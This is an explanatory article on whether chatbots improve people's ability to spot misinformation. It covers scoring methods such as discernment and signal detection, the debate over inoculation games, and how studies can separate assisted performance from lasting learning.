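# Can conversational AI assistants help people detect misinformation, and do the gains last after the assistance is withdrawn?

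## What would it mean for a chatbot to make someone better at spotting misinformation?

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Since ChatGPT's release in 2022, people have been able to ask about a doubtful claim using a chatbot, or conversational assistant, which is a program that replies in ordinary language and can discuss its replies. Becoming "better at spotting misinformation" could mean judging claims more accurately while using the chatbot, or judging new claims more accurately once its help is gone. Researchers have looked for both effects, and a chatbot could produce one without the other.

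Suppose a woman scrolling on her phone sees a photograph of a flooded airport, with a headline saying that a storm closed the city's airport this morning. She half believes it and pastes both into a chatbot, which replies that the airport is open and that the photograph shows a flood in another country several years ago. Researchers call this an out-of-context image, meaning an authentic photograph paired with a caption that misstates what it shows. The chatbot's reply could help her in four ways.

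| Outcome | What she judges | When | Does she have the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better verdict | The airport headline | During the conversation or just after it | Yes |
| Lasting correction | The airport headline | Weeks later | No |
| Same-day skill | A headline she never discussed with the chatbot | The same day | No |
| Lasting skill | A headline she never discussed with the chatbot | Weeks later | No |

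The better verdict is an *assistance effect*, the difference a chatbot makes to judgements of the items it is helping with. This effect changes her *assisted accuracy*, the share of items she judges correctly after discussing them with the chatbot. The two kinds of skill affect her *unaided accuracy*, the share she judges correctly with no chatbot available. Unaided accuracy has to be tested on *unseen items*, which she has not met before and the chatbot has never discussed.

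The remaining outcomes differ in how much they depend on retention and transfer, two terms from the psychology of learning. Pan and Bjork (2020) define *retention* as the maintenance of knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years, and *transfer* as the ability to apply them in situations other than those of the training. A lasting correction needs only retention, same-day skill needs transfer and hardly any retention, and lasting skill needs both. Lasting skill is therefore probably the hardest of the four to produce, and it is among the slowest to measure. In every case, "better" means better at telling true headlines from false ones, which researchers call discernment and score separately from general suspicion. Someone who doubted every headline would catch all the false ones but would also reject the true ones, so she would be no better at telling them apart.

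Any of these outcomes can happen without the others. If she takes the chatbot's word, her judgment about the airport improves, but a month later she may remember the picture and forget the correction. Even if she remembers it, knowing that the airport stayed open won't help her judge a photograph of a crowded hospital. A lasting correction can also follow a conversation that left her unconvinced, if she opens the chatbot's links the next morning.

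She can also gain skill without changing her verdict. She may have judged the airport headline correctly before she asked, so that the chatbot had nothing to correct, and still learn that old photographs are often reused with new captions. If she looks hard at photographs until bedtime and then drops the habit, her skill has improved only for that day. The tip may also take practice to be useful, in which case she may show no gain that evening but a real one a month later. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes an actual case of one gain without another, a month-long study in which the chatbot raised accuracy during conversations but unaided judgement of new items did not improve.

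### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of psychology experiments on the difference between what people can do during practice and what they retain. It defines *performance* as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can measure during or immediately after practice, and *learning* as the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. An observer can see only performance during practice, and has to infer learning from a later test.

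Soderstrom and Bjork give the example of a swimmer with an hour a day to improve three strokes. She can practise each stroke in one twenty-minute block, or switch every ten minutes and come back to each stroke once. The experiments they review suggest that the single blocks may bring faster gains within the session, but that switching helps her retain more. A coach who timed her at the end of the hour could easily choose the schedule that is worse for retention.

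Learning can also happen without showing in performance. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, one group of rats explored a maze for ten days without a reward and made as many errors as rats that never received one. When the experimenters introduced food on day 11, the group's errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had been rewarded from the start, because they had already been learning the maze.

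According to the review, learners also tend to judge how much they are learning by how well they do during practice, so they sometimes prefer the conditions that teach them less. The woman's impression that a chatbot is teaching her to spot fakes is therefore weak evidence that it is.

The standard remedy is to test more than once. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, which covers physiotherapy and medical education, distinguishes a test straight after practice, a retention test after a rest of usually a few hours or days, and a transfer test in which the learner adapts the skill to a different situation. The rest lets temporary effects fade. An hour after a chatbot conversation, those effects may not have faded, so a good score on unseen headlines could reflect either a new skill or a temporary increase in alertness.

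Most of the experiments behind the distinction between performance and learning concern movement and verbal memory, and news judgement may behave differently. They give a reason to test the four outcomes separately, but they do not predict how a chatbot will affect any of them. The gap between performance and learning could be wider here, because an assisted verdict is partly the chatbot's work, whereas a swimmer's lap times are her own.

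### How an assistant checks a claim

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) until it has produced an answer. It bases these predictions on patterns learned from a very large body of text during training. Anku Rani, one of the researchers on the month-long study, complains in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that users forget this and treat the systems as magical. Training alone may be enough for a chatbot to answer correctly about an old rumour that many websites have debunked, since the training text is likely to include the debunking.

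The model's training is not enough to check this morning's airport headline, because it ended before the storm. Many assistants therefore search the web. The software sends a query and passes the text of the pages it finds to the model, which writes an answer from them, often with links. The answer depends heavily on which pages turned up, and in the first hours of an event there may be few reliable ones. The research team told MIT News that chatbots are particularly vulnerable to mistakes during emotionally charged breaking news, which is also when many people most want something checked.

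Unlike a search engine or a published fact-check, a chatbot can respond to the woman's own objections, such as that the airport in the picture looks like hers. It can *tell* her its verdict, list the facts behind it and argue the point if she resists. Or it can *ask* her which other outlets report the closure, where the photograph first appeared and what the airport's own website would show. A conversation in which the chatbot asks guiding questions before, or instead of, giving its verdict is a *Socratic dialogue*. Telling gets her to a better verdict faster, while asking makes her do some of the work. That work could plausibly help her judge the next headline, though she may lose patience first. Valdemar Danry, who led the month-long study with Rani, describes the choice as a trade-off between speed and effort.

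### How many people use chatbots for news, and for checking

Surveys measure both getting news from a chatbot and using one to check a story, two habits that are easy to confuse. A person can get news from a chatbot without ever questioning it, or read newspapers and turn to a chatbot only when a story looks wrong.

Most people still don't get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use them for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people overall call AI their main source. The Pew Research Center asked a looser question in August 2026. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and that 65% never do.

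The two organisations seem to disagree about the American trend. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which summarises results from 48 markets, lists the United States among the countries with no increase. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Most of the growth in Pew's figures is in the answers "sometimes" (from 7% to 12%) and "rarely" (from 16% to 20%), and a question about weekly use could miss much of that growth.

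For checking, the numbers vary far more with the question:

- The polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults in March 2026 why they use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 24% chose fact-checking something they had seen online or heard from someone, and 56% said they never use chatbots for politics at all. The question set no time period, so a single check last year counts as much as a daily habit.
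- Pew asked 5,273 US adults in October 2026 about the midterm elections only. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, puts the share using chatbots for election information at 8%. Of those, 71% were checking the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report on the survey by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. That works out at roughly 6% of all adults, and the 71% rests on 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.
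- Among people who use chatbots for news, the Reuters Institute found that 33% ask them to assess how reliable a source is. This comes to perhaps 3% of everyone surveyed, and judging a source is not quite the same as judging a claim.

A sizeable minority of Americans appear to have checked a political claim with a chatbot, though far fewer appear to have done so for any particular election. None of the three figures covers health rumours, scams or celebrity hoaxes. All three are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* cautions that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check.

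### Does it matter whether the skill lasts?

Lasting skill matters mainly because people don't check most of the claims they see. No survey cited here measures this, but it seems very likely given how people get news. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used way of getting news online, with 54% of people using them across the Reuters Institute's 48 markets, and people there often come across news while doing something else. Even when Americans want to know more about a breaking story, few turn to a chatbot first. In a Pew poll covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% said they look first to a preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 1% to a chatbot.

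People also have to use their own judgement to decide which claims to check with a chatbot. The woman asked about the airport because she already half doubted the headline. If it had looked ordinary to her, she would have scrolled on, and even an excellent fact-checking assistant could not have helped her.

There is a decent case that keeping the skill without the assistant matters less than it sounds, because the assistant will usually be at hand. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. People who avoid chatbots still meet AI answers in search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Calculators weakened mental arithmetic, and most people seem content with that.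 If a tool reliably gives the right answer on demand, it is not obvious why anyone should practise doing without it.

The comparison with calculators holds only in part. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, but Haner reports that 57% of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. That figure covers only what users notice, so it is not an error rate, and noticing a mistake takes the same unaided judgement that the tool is supposed to make unnecessary. Access is also uneven. Gottfried and colleagues report that roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Search summaries appear only when somebody searches, and Google turns its own off for some news queries, especially those about breaking stories.

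An assistant that flagged doubtful posts unprompted would answer part of this objection, since the user wouldn't have to doubt them first. If the assistant waits for a question, the argument from availability works best for people who already check often and have a fairly good sense of when to check, and worst for someone half-reading a feed.

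## How is the ability to tell real news from fake scored?

Researchers usually test news judgement by showing people a mix of real and fake headlines and asking either whether each one is accurate or how accurate it is on a scale, often of four or seven points. The answers can be scored in several ways, and a person can improve on one score but not on another.

### Percentage correct

The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of items a person judges correctly. Assisted and unaided accuracy both use this score. The weakness of the score is that it depends on the mix of real and fake items. Someone who calls every headline fake scores 50% when half the headlines are fake and 80% when four-fifths are.

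It helps to score fake and real items separately. Let H be the share of fake items that a person calls fake, and F the share of real items that she calls fake. Her accuracy is H on the fake items and 1 − F on the real ones. If she calls everything fake, H and F are both 1, so it is clear that she isn't telling real items from fake ones.

Many studies have tested people only or mainly on fake news. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that this is a mistake for most purposes. Real news is far more common on social media than fake news, so a general increase in distrust mostly affects true reports. Disbelieving a true report also often means holding a false belief. For example, a person who rejects accurate news that a vaccine works may conclude that it doesn't. An intervention that lowered belief in real and fake news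 equally would look like a success if tested only on fake news, but could do more harm than good.

### Discernment as a difference in ratings

Their preferred outcome is discernment, which researchers usually calculate as:

discernment = average accuracy rating of real items − average accuracy rating of fakes

With yes-or-no answers, the score is H − F, the share of real items judged real minus the share of fake items judged real. Guay and colleagues advise using this difference as the main outcome, then analyzing real and fake items separately to see where any change came from. They also point out that the difference assumes believing a fake item is as bad as believing a true one is good. Researchers who would weight the two differently should say so before they collect data.

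Looking at true and false news separately matters because people who judge news very differently can have the same discernment. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, imagine one study in which people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, and another in which they accept 80% and 50%. Discernment is 30 percentage points in both, even though people in the first study doubt half of the true news and people in the second believe half of the false news.

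A less obvious problem with averaging ratings is that a rating depends partly on how somebody uses the scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, illustrate this with student essays. When Higham moved from Canada, where the average essay got about 70%, to Britain, where it got about 62%, he had to change the marks on his first batch, although his opinion of the essays stayed the same.

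They then model a seven-point test in which people's underlying ability stays constant. If people use the whole scale about equally, the average ratings of real and fake items differ by 0.997 points. If they answer mostly with 1s and 7s, the difference is 2.180 points. A chatbot that only made people's ratings more extreme could therefore appear to double their discernment.

### Signal detection

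Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell real news from fake from how suspicious they are. It assumes that each headline gives the person some impression of how fake it looks. Fake headlines look more fake on average, but the impressions overlap with those of real headlines, so the person needs a cut-off beyond which they call a headline fake. Their ability depends on how far apart their impressions of real and fake headlines are, while the cut-off depends on how suspicious they choose to be.

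If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, two formulas recover these quantities from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and a d′ of 0 means no ability to tell real news from fake. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres. A negative c means a leaning towards answering "fake", and a positive c means a leaning towards "real".

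Here, fake news is the "signal" that a person tries to detect. Many papers treat real news as the signal instead, including *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, in which a "hit" is a true item that someone judges to be true. Switching the signal from fake to real news leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

Suppose the woman who asked about the flooded airport takes a test and labels as fake 80% of the fake items and 30% of the real ones. The table shows that result and two invented results from a later test.

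| | H | F | Correct if half the items are fake | Correct if four-fifths are fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.30 | 75% | 78% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| She misses more fakes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 65% | 62% | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| She becomes more suspicious | 0.90 | 0.47 | 72% | 83% | 1.37 | −0.60 |

When H falls to 0.60 and F stays the same, her d′ drops by more than 40%. She has become worse at telling fake items from real ones, and she now leans slightly towards answering "real". Her accuracy on real items alone doesn't reveal this change, because it is 70% both times.

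When H rises to 0.90 and F to about 0.47, she catches more fakes, but her d′ stays the same. She has moved her cut-off, which makes her more suspicious but no better at telling real news from fake. Her percentage correct rises on the test made up mostly of fakes and falls on the evenly split one, so a researcher could report an improvement or a decline by choosing the mix. H − F also falls, from 0.50 to about 0.43, even though her sensitivity hasn't changed.

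That extra suspicion would do much more harm in an ordinary feed, where fakes are scarce. If 50 of every 1,000 headlines were fake, she would catch five more fakes than before but reject nearly 160 more real stories.

If the two bell curves differ in width, d′ changes somewhat with the cut-off, although it is meant to be independent of it. The formulas also fail when a person catches every fake, which is more likely on a short test, because H is then 1 and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of fakes caught and 1 to the number shown, so eight out of eight becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 0.94.

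With a rating scale, researchers don't have to assume bell curves. They plot H against F using each point on the scale as the cut-off, then measure the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen fake item will seem more fake to someone than a randomly chosen real one. In the model that Higham and colleagues used, the area varied by only 0.019 across different ways of using the scale, while the difference in average ratings varied by 1.183.

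### Skill or suspicion: the dispute over inoculation games

The distinction has mattered most in research on inoculation, a training method that exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they will recognise real attempts. In the browser game Bad News, players run a fake news outlet for about 15 minutes and practise six manipulation techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Early studies found that people rated fake posts as less reliable after playing.

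Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of those studies using the area under the curve. One was a 2020 experiment by Basol and colleagues, in which people who played Bad News mostly became more suspicious. Their area under the curve went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that chance could easily explain, while their response bias rose from 0.07 to 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean a stronger leaning towards "false". People who played Tetris instead barely changed on either measure.

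In some of the data, players got better at telling real news from fake, but there were other possible explanations. In a survey inside the game Bad News, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91 among 13,564 players. The researchers had invented the fake items, but the two true items came from major news events that many players would have recognised. In an experiment with the game Go Viral!, the area rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group.

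Independent data gave a similar result. Basol's experiment had used only three true posts, so four teams of students at the University of Victoria repeated it with eight. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that among people who played the game, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts fell by 0.51. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well people tell true posts from false ones, didn't change.

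One of the inoculation researchers' two main replies was to change the game. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added a short exercise in which players rated headlines and learned whether they were right. In two randomised experiments, this improved accuracy on both real and fake items compared with the game alone. In four non-randomised surveys inside the games, the gain came mainly from real news. The exercise was meant to correct the undue suspicion that critics had described, so this reply partly accepts their criticism.

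The other reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), was a much larger analysis. It pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without increasing response bias. The psychologist Tom Stafford finds this fairly persuasive, but notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies shared a flaw, such as fakes with unrealistically clear giveaways, adding more of them would not remove it.

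A later test suggests that results can depend heavily on a handful of headlines. An Indian study of 1,002 people had found one of the largest improvements from Bad News, but everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order for about half of them. The area was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Even the people who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so easier headlines can't fully explain the earlier result.

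Both sides now use signal detection, and their results may differ partly because of sample size. A pooled sample of 37,025 people can reveal gains too small for a study of 150 to detect. The results on suspicion are harder to reconcile. Independent tests suggest that the game Bad News, at least without feedback, often makes people more suspicious of real and fake news alike, and that any improvement in telling them apart is probably small. A chatbot study that reported only how many fakes people caught couldn't show whether they had become more skilled or just more suspicious.

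### How the choice of items changes the score

Signal detection accounts for suspicion, but it cannot correct for a badly chosen set of items. If the real items are so famous that everyone accepts them, scores on those items cannot improve. If an item is familiar, a person may remember the answer instead of judging it. This is a risk with fakes that fact-checkers have already debunked, since some participants will have seen the debunking.

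Pfänder and Altay found that people were more inclined to doubt news when the headline came with a picture or when the news favoured the other political side, but neither made a detectable difference to discernment. Discernment was lower in studies with yes-or-no answers than in studies with a four-point scale. A researcher who changed the answer scale between two tests could therefore mistake its effect for a change in people's discernment.

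A test needs enough headlines that one odd one doesn't skew the result, but few enough that people don't tire. The Indian study used only two real headlines, so one odd headline could decide half the result. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements and declined after about 30, as people increasingly answered "fake". Most of their participants stopped well before 30, so the decline comes from an unusually persistent minority.

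The kind of fake may matter most, because each kind calls for a different sort of judgement:

- *Invented text* reports something that didn't happen. A reader can ask whether the story is plausible, who published it and whether anyone else has reported it.
- *A generated image* shows a scene that no camera recorded. Sometimes there are visible faults, such as garbled lettering or an impossible shadow, but a good one may have none.
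- *An out-of-context image*, like the airport photograph, has no visible faults to find. What gives it away is the mismatch between the caption and the picture's actual time or place.

Someone who had learned to spot fakes by looking for badly drawn hands would judge the airport photograph to be real, which is correct in one sense. A good score on one kind of fake is therefore weak evidence that a person can detect the others, and an average over all three kinds can hide a gain on one and a loss on another.

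Scores also depend on whether people are asked if a story is true or if a machine made it. These are different questions, because a language model can accurately summarise a true story and a person can write a false one. Loth and colleagues therefore asked for a separate rating on each. A study that treats everything machine-made as fake does not measure the ability to spot misinformation.

### How well people do without help

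People are better at telling true news from false than public worry about fake news might suggest. Pfänder and Altay combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries who had received no intervention. On average, participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. About 80% of the individuals for whom they had raw data scored above zero on discernment.

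That figure of 1.12 is a Cohen's d, the gap between average ratings in standard deviations. It differs from d′ and is open to the objection about how people use scales. But where the raw data allowed it, Pfänder and Altay repeated the analysis with d′ and c, and their main findings held.

People tended to err towards doubt. They were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by a modest 0.32 standard deviations. A chatbot could help by exposing false stories or by reassuring people about true stories they wrongly doubt, and there may be more room for improvement in accepting true stories.

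These averages probably overstate how well people judge news in everyday life. Asking whether a headline is accurate makes people pay attention to accuracy. Most of the fake headlines also came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which may favour claims that are clearly false. In three of the articles, people instead rated headlines collected from news outlets soon after they were published. These 10,170 participants, all American, showed lower discernment and tended to believe too much. Recent headlines that fact-checkers haven't selected seem closer to what someone might paste into a chatbot, so the lower figures may be the better guide here.

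People appear to be almost unable to tell whether a news text was written by AI or a human. Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants on texts from six language models. Participants rated machine-written and human-written texts almost the same on whether a human wrote them, and similarly on whether the news was legitimate. This held even for small models that anyone can download. All six models are now more than two years old.

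However, only about 2% of the texts were human-written, so the comparison is weak. The result also concerns who wrote the text, so it does not show that people cannot tell true stories from false ones when a machine has written both.

### Confidence and sharing

Some studies also ask people how confident they are, or whether they would share an item. These answers are useful, but they can't replace a measure of discernment.

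People can become more confident in their judgements without becoming more skilled. Basol and colleagues asked for a confidence rating with every judgement and reported that Bad News raised confidence, but the reanalysis of the same experiment found no reliable gain in discrimination. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* found that school students' confidence in their ability to check sources did not predict their ratings of either true or false news. Ideally, people would become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. A chatbot that raised confidence in right and wrong judgements alike would make its users' mistakes harder to correct.

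Willingness to share depends on habit as well as belief. Some people share a lot of everything, so counting only the false items they share would make active users look gullible. Guay and colleagues recommend comparing true and false items for sharing too. A person can also share something she knows is false as a joke, or believe something and not share it.

People who score well when asked directly whether news is real may not do as well in a social media feed, where nobody prompts them to judge it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that inoculation helps people recognise manipulation techniques when a researcher tests them directly, but it is unclear whether they notice those techniques unprompted. Most experiments on chatbots ask people directly, so their scores measure what people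 can do when they are trying.

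## What must a study include to separate help from learning?

If researchers let people discuss headlines with a chatbot and then count the correct verdicts, the score measures assisted accuracy on one set of headlines on one occasion. It doesn't show how much the chatbot helped or whether anyone learned from it. To find that out, researchers have to compare scores, and it is easy to compare the wrong ones. Each component they add to this basic design rules out a particular false conclusion.

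### Tests with and without the chatbot

People who judge 85% of headlines correctly after talking to a chatbot might have managed 80% alone, so a study needs an *unaided pre-test*, in which they judge the headlines before the conversation, to measure their starting point. The pre-test also shows whether there is room for improvement, since people who already get nearly everything right can't gain much.

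Researchers need to score the assisted phase too, even if they only care about learning. When people do no better on later headlines, the chatbot may have helped them without teaching them, it may have given bad advice, or they may have ignored it. People may also use the chatbot less than researchers expect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI while 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Only about 70% of those allowed to use AI did. The main analysis still compared all students allowed to use AI with all those forbidden to, because students who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

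A study must test people without the chatbot, on items they haven't seen before. Otherwise, researchers may mistake the chatbot's work for the user's learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* that education research often makes this mistake. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies on how ChatGPT and similar tools affect "student learning". It found a large improvement in academic performance (0.7 standard deviations), but this probably reflects success on the task at hand rather than learning. The test needs new headlines because people could remember the verdicts on those they had already seen.

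The study must also ensure that participants get no help during the unaided test. Contractor and Reyes put two supervisors in each room, but students in the AI group still broke the rules of the first test more often than the others. The researchers estimate that this could account for about a fifth of the group's immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, a week later. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), an experiment with programming students, the early tests were take-home work, and students could use chatbots while doing them. The delayed test, about six weeks after the lesson, was on paper in a supervised exam. The delayed scores are therefore more trustworthy, but they are harder to compare with the earlier ones because the setting changed as well as the date.

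Researchers who test news judgement online can ask people not to consult a chatbot, but they can't easily check whether people comply. If people who have just spent half an hour with a chatbot are more likely to use one during the test, their "unaided" scores will overstate their skill.

### Testing again later

A *delayed test* helps distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones, such as extra alertness or tiredness. The length of the delay matters. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes an experiment that tested people either immediately or about 10 or 30 days after they read an inoculation message. Earlier work had found no significant decay after one week, so a test at that point could have made the effect look more durable than it was.

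A single delayed test also can't show how quickly a skill declined. A skill lost overnight and one that faded steadily over a month would produce the same result on day 30. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review, reports that most inoculation studies have not examined how effects decay over time.

Adding more tests creates another problem, because taking a test can strengthen what people learned. In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) showed people an inoculation video and tested them 48 hours later. Those who had also rated social media posts right after the video were still 0.42 standard deviations better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. Those who hadn't taken the immediate test were effectively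 no better than the control group, with a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations. A second experiment, with a game instead of a video, gave very similar results.

An immediate test also gives people practice, so a study that gives one to everybody may overstate how long the chatbot's lessons last on their own. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning some people to take only the delayed test. That group's experience is probably closer to ordinary life, where chatbot conversations aren't followed by a quiz. The immediate test may have a different effect after a conversation than after a video or a game, particularly if the chatbot has already made the person practise.

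### Why before-and-after scores mislead

Even with all of these tests, a study that follows only one group can't show that a month of chatbot use caused a fall in unaided accuracy, because scores change for many other reasons. People get better at a task as they become used to it, and worse as they tire. By the third session they may be bored and click through just to get paid. The last set of headlines may also be harder than the first.

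Loth and colleagues found that accuracy can rise over the first 15 to 20 items and fall after about 30, even without any training. A researcher who had inserted a chatbot conversation after the fifth item could have credited it with the improvement, or blamed it for the decline if it had come after the 25th.

The exact turning points deserve little weight because the reported figures conflict. Loth and colleagues report that each participant judged at least five texts, with a median of 12, but 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is only about two each. The general pattern is still plausible. Participants in a chatbot study could tire after fewer items, since each item may involve several rounds of conversation.

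People also forget, with or without AI. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who were never allowed to use AI scored 56.9% on the first test after studying and 50.0% a week later. The AI group's scores fell too. If the researchers had studied only that group, they could easily have concluded that AI weakened students' memory of the topic.

A *no-AI control* deals with all of these influences at once. Researchers randomly assign some people to do the same judging tasks on the same schedule without the chatbot. Practice, fatigue, boredom and harder headlines should affect both groups about equally, so the control group's change is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Subtracting it gives the *difference-in-differences*:

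effect of the chatbot = (chatbot group's last score − its first score) − (control group's last score − its first score)

Here is an invented example, with the first test taken before anyone uses the chatbot:

| | First unaided test | Last unaided test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | 72% | 62% | −10 points |
| No-AI control | 71% | 63% | −8 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −2 points |

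The chatbot group fell 10 points, but the control group fell 8 without using a chatbot. Only 2 points of the decline can be attributed to the chatbot, and even those might be due to chance. If the chatbot group had instead stayed at 72% while the control group fell 8 points, a before-and-after comparison would have shown no effect, even though the chatbot had prevented an 8-point decline.

Subtracting one group's change from the other's shows the chatbot's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Researchers can make that likely by assigning people to the groups at random, but not by comparing people who already use chatbots with people who avoid them.

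### What the control group should do

What the control group does instead of using AI affects what the comparison means. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave one group an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it for the last three. The control group worked through the same problems alone, and anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution. The control group did better on the last three problems, but it had also had more practice solving fractions without help, so its lead could mean that the AI did harm, that practice did good, or both. In a news study, a control group that judges headlines without ever learning the answers gets much less useful practice, so a group using a chatbot would outperform it more easily.

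The disruption of losing the assistant can also affect scores. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, the assistant's sidebar disappeared without warning while the controls' screen never changed, so the disruption alone might have lowered the assisted group's scores. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the controls a sidebar too, containing solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point.

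A plain control group can't show whether the conversation itself mattered. Someone who talks to a chatbot about the airport photograph also learns where it came from, and she could have learned that from a short article. An *active control* group receives the same facts as static text. If it improves as much as the chatbot group, the facts were enough. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), which reports a three-country experiment, included an active control group and another group that received only links.

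Giving a comparison group the same facts is hard because a chatbot chooses its facts to suit each person. A standard fact-check lacks both this tailoring and the back-and-forth. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) separated the two in a study of conspiracy beliefs by giving some people a single AI-written message tailored to their own reasons for believing. This message still reduced belief, so the back-and-forth was apparently not essential. However, the study measured belief in one claim, and conversation might matter more for teaching a skill.

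Costello and colleagues also had a third group talk to the AI about something irrelevant, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. This guards against *regression to the mean*, the tendency for more ordinary scores to follow unusually high or low ones. The analysis included only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100, and some of them had probably given a higher rating than they would on another day. Their average could fall at the second rating even if the AI changed nobody's mind. For the same reason, average scores could rise in a study that recruited people because they had scored badly on a news quiz.

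### Comparable items and comparable people

If everyone sees headline set A before the conversation and set B after it, a difference in difficulty between the sets can look like learning or decline. An easier second set was one suspected reason for the large gains in the Indian study of the Bad News game. Rotating items solves most of the problem. Half the participants see A first and half see B first, so each set appears equally often at each stage. With three sessions, researchers need three sets and at least three orders. Contractor and Reyes rotated essay questions, writing two for each topic and randomizing which one each student answered first.

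A control group that sees the same items also protects against differences in difficulty, so rotating the item sets matters most in studies without one. Rotation is still useful with a control group because it can show whether a gain depends on the set. For example, if set B contained several old photographs with new captions, and the chatbot had just explained that trick, people might improve on set B but not on other fakes.

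Researchers also have to *track dropouts*, because the average score can change even if nobody's judgement does. It rises if the people who find the task hardest leave after the first session, and falls if bored experts leave. In a study with two groups, the greater danger is that different kinds of people leave each group, because the groups are then no longer comparable, even if people were randomly assigned to them.

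Researchers can create the same problem when they exclude participants. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could meet the second requirement by asking the AI for answers, but controls had to solve the problems themselves. The control group shrank from 163 to 120 people and the AI group only from 191 to 185. Among those who remained, the controls solved 74% of the final problems and the AI group 57%. Some of that 17-point gap may have arisen because the exclusions removed people who struggled with fractions, and did so mainly in the control group.

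Liu and colleagues acknowledged this and ran a second experiment, basing exclusions on a pre-test everyone took without AI. This time they lost about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls, and the gap remained but was much smaller, at 6 points (77% against 71%). The uneven exclusions may not explain the whole difference between the experiments, since the researchers also changed other details, including the controls' sidebar. Still, a reader who saw only the first experiment would probably have overestimated the harm.

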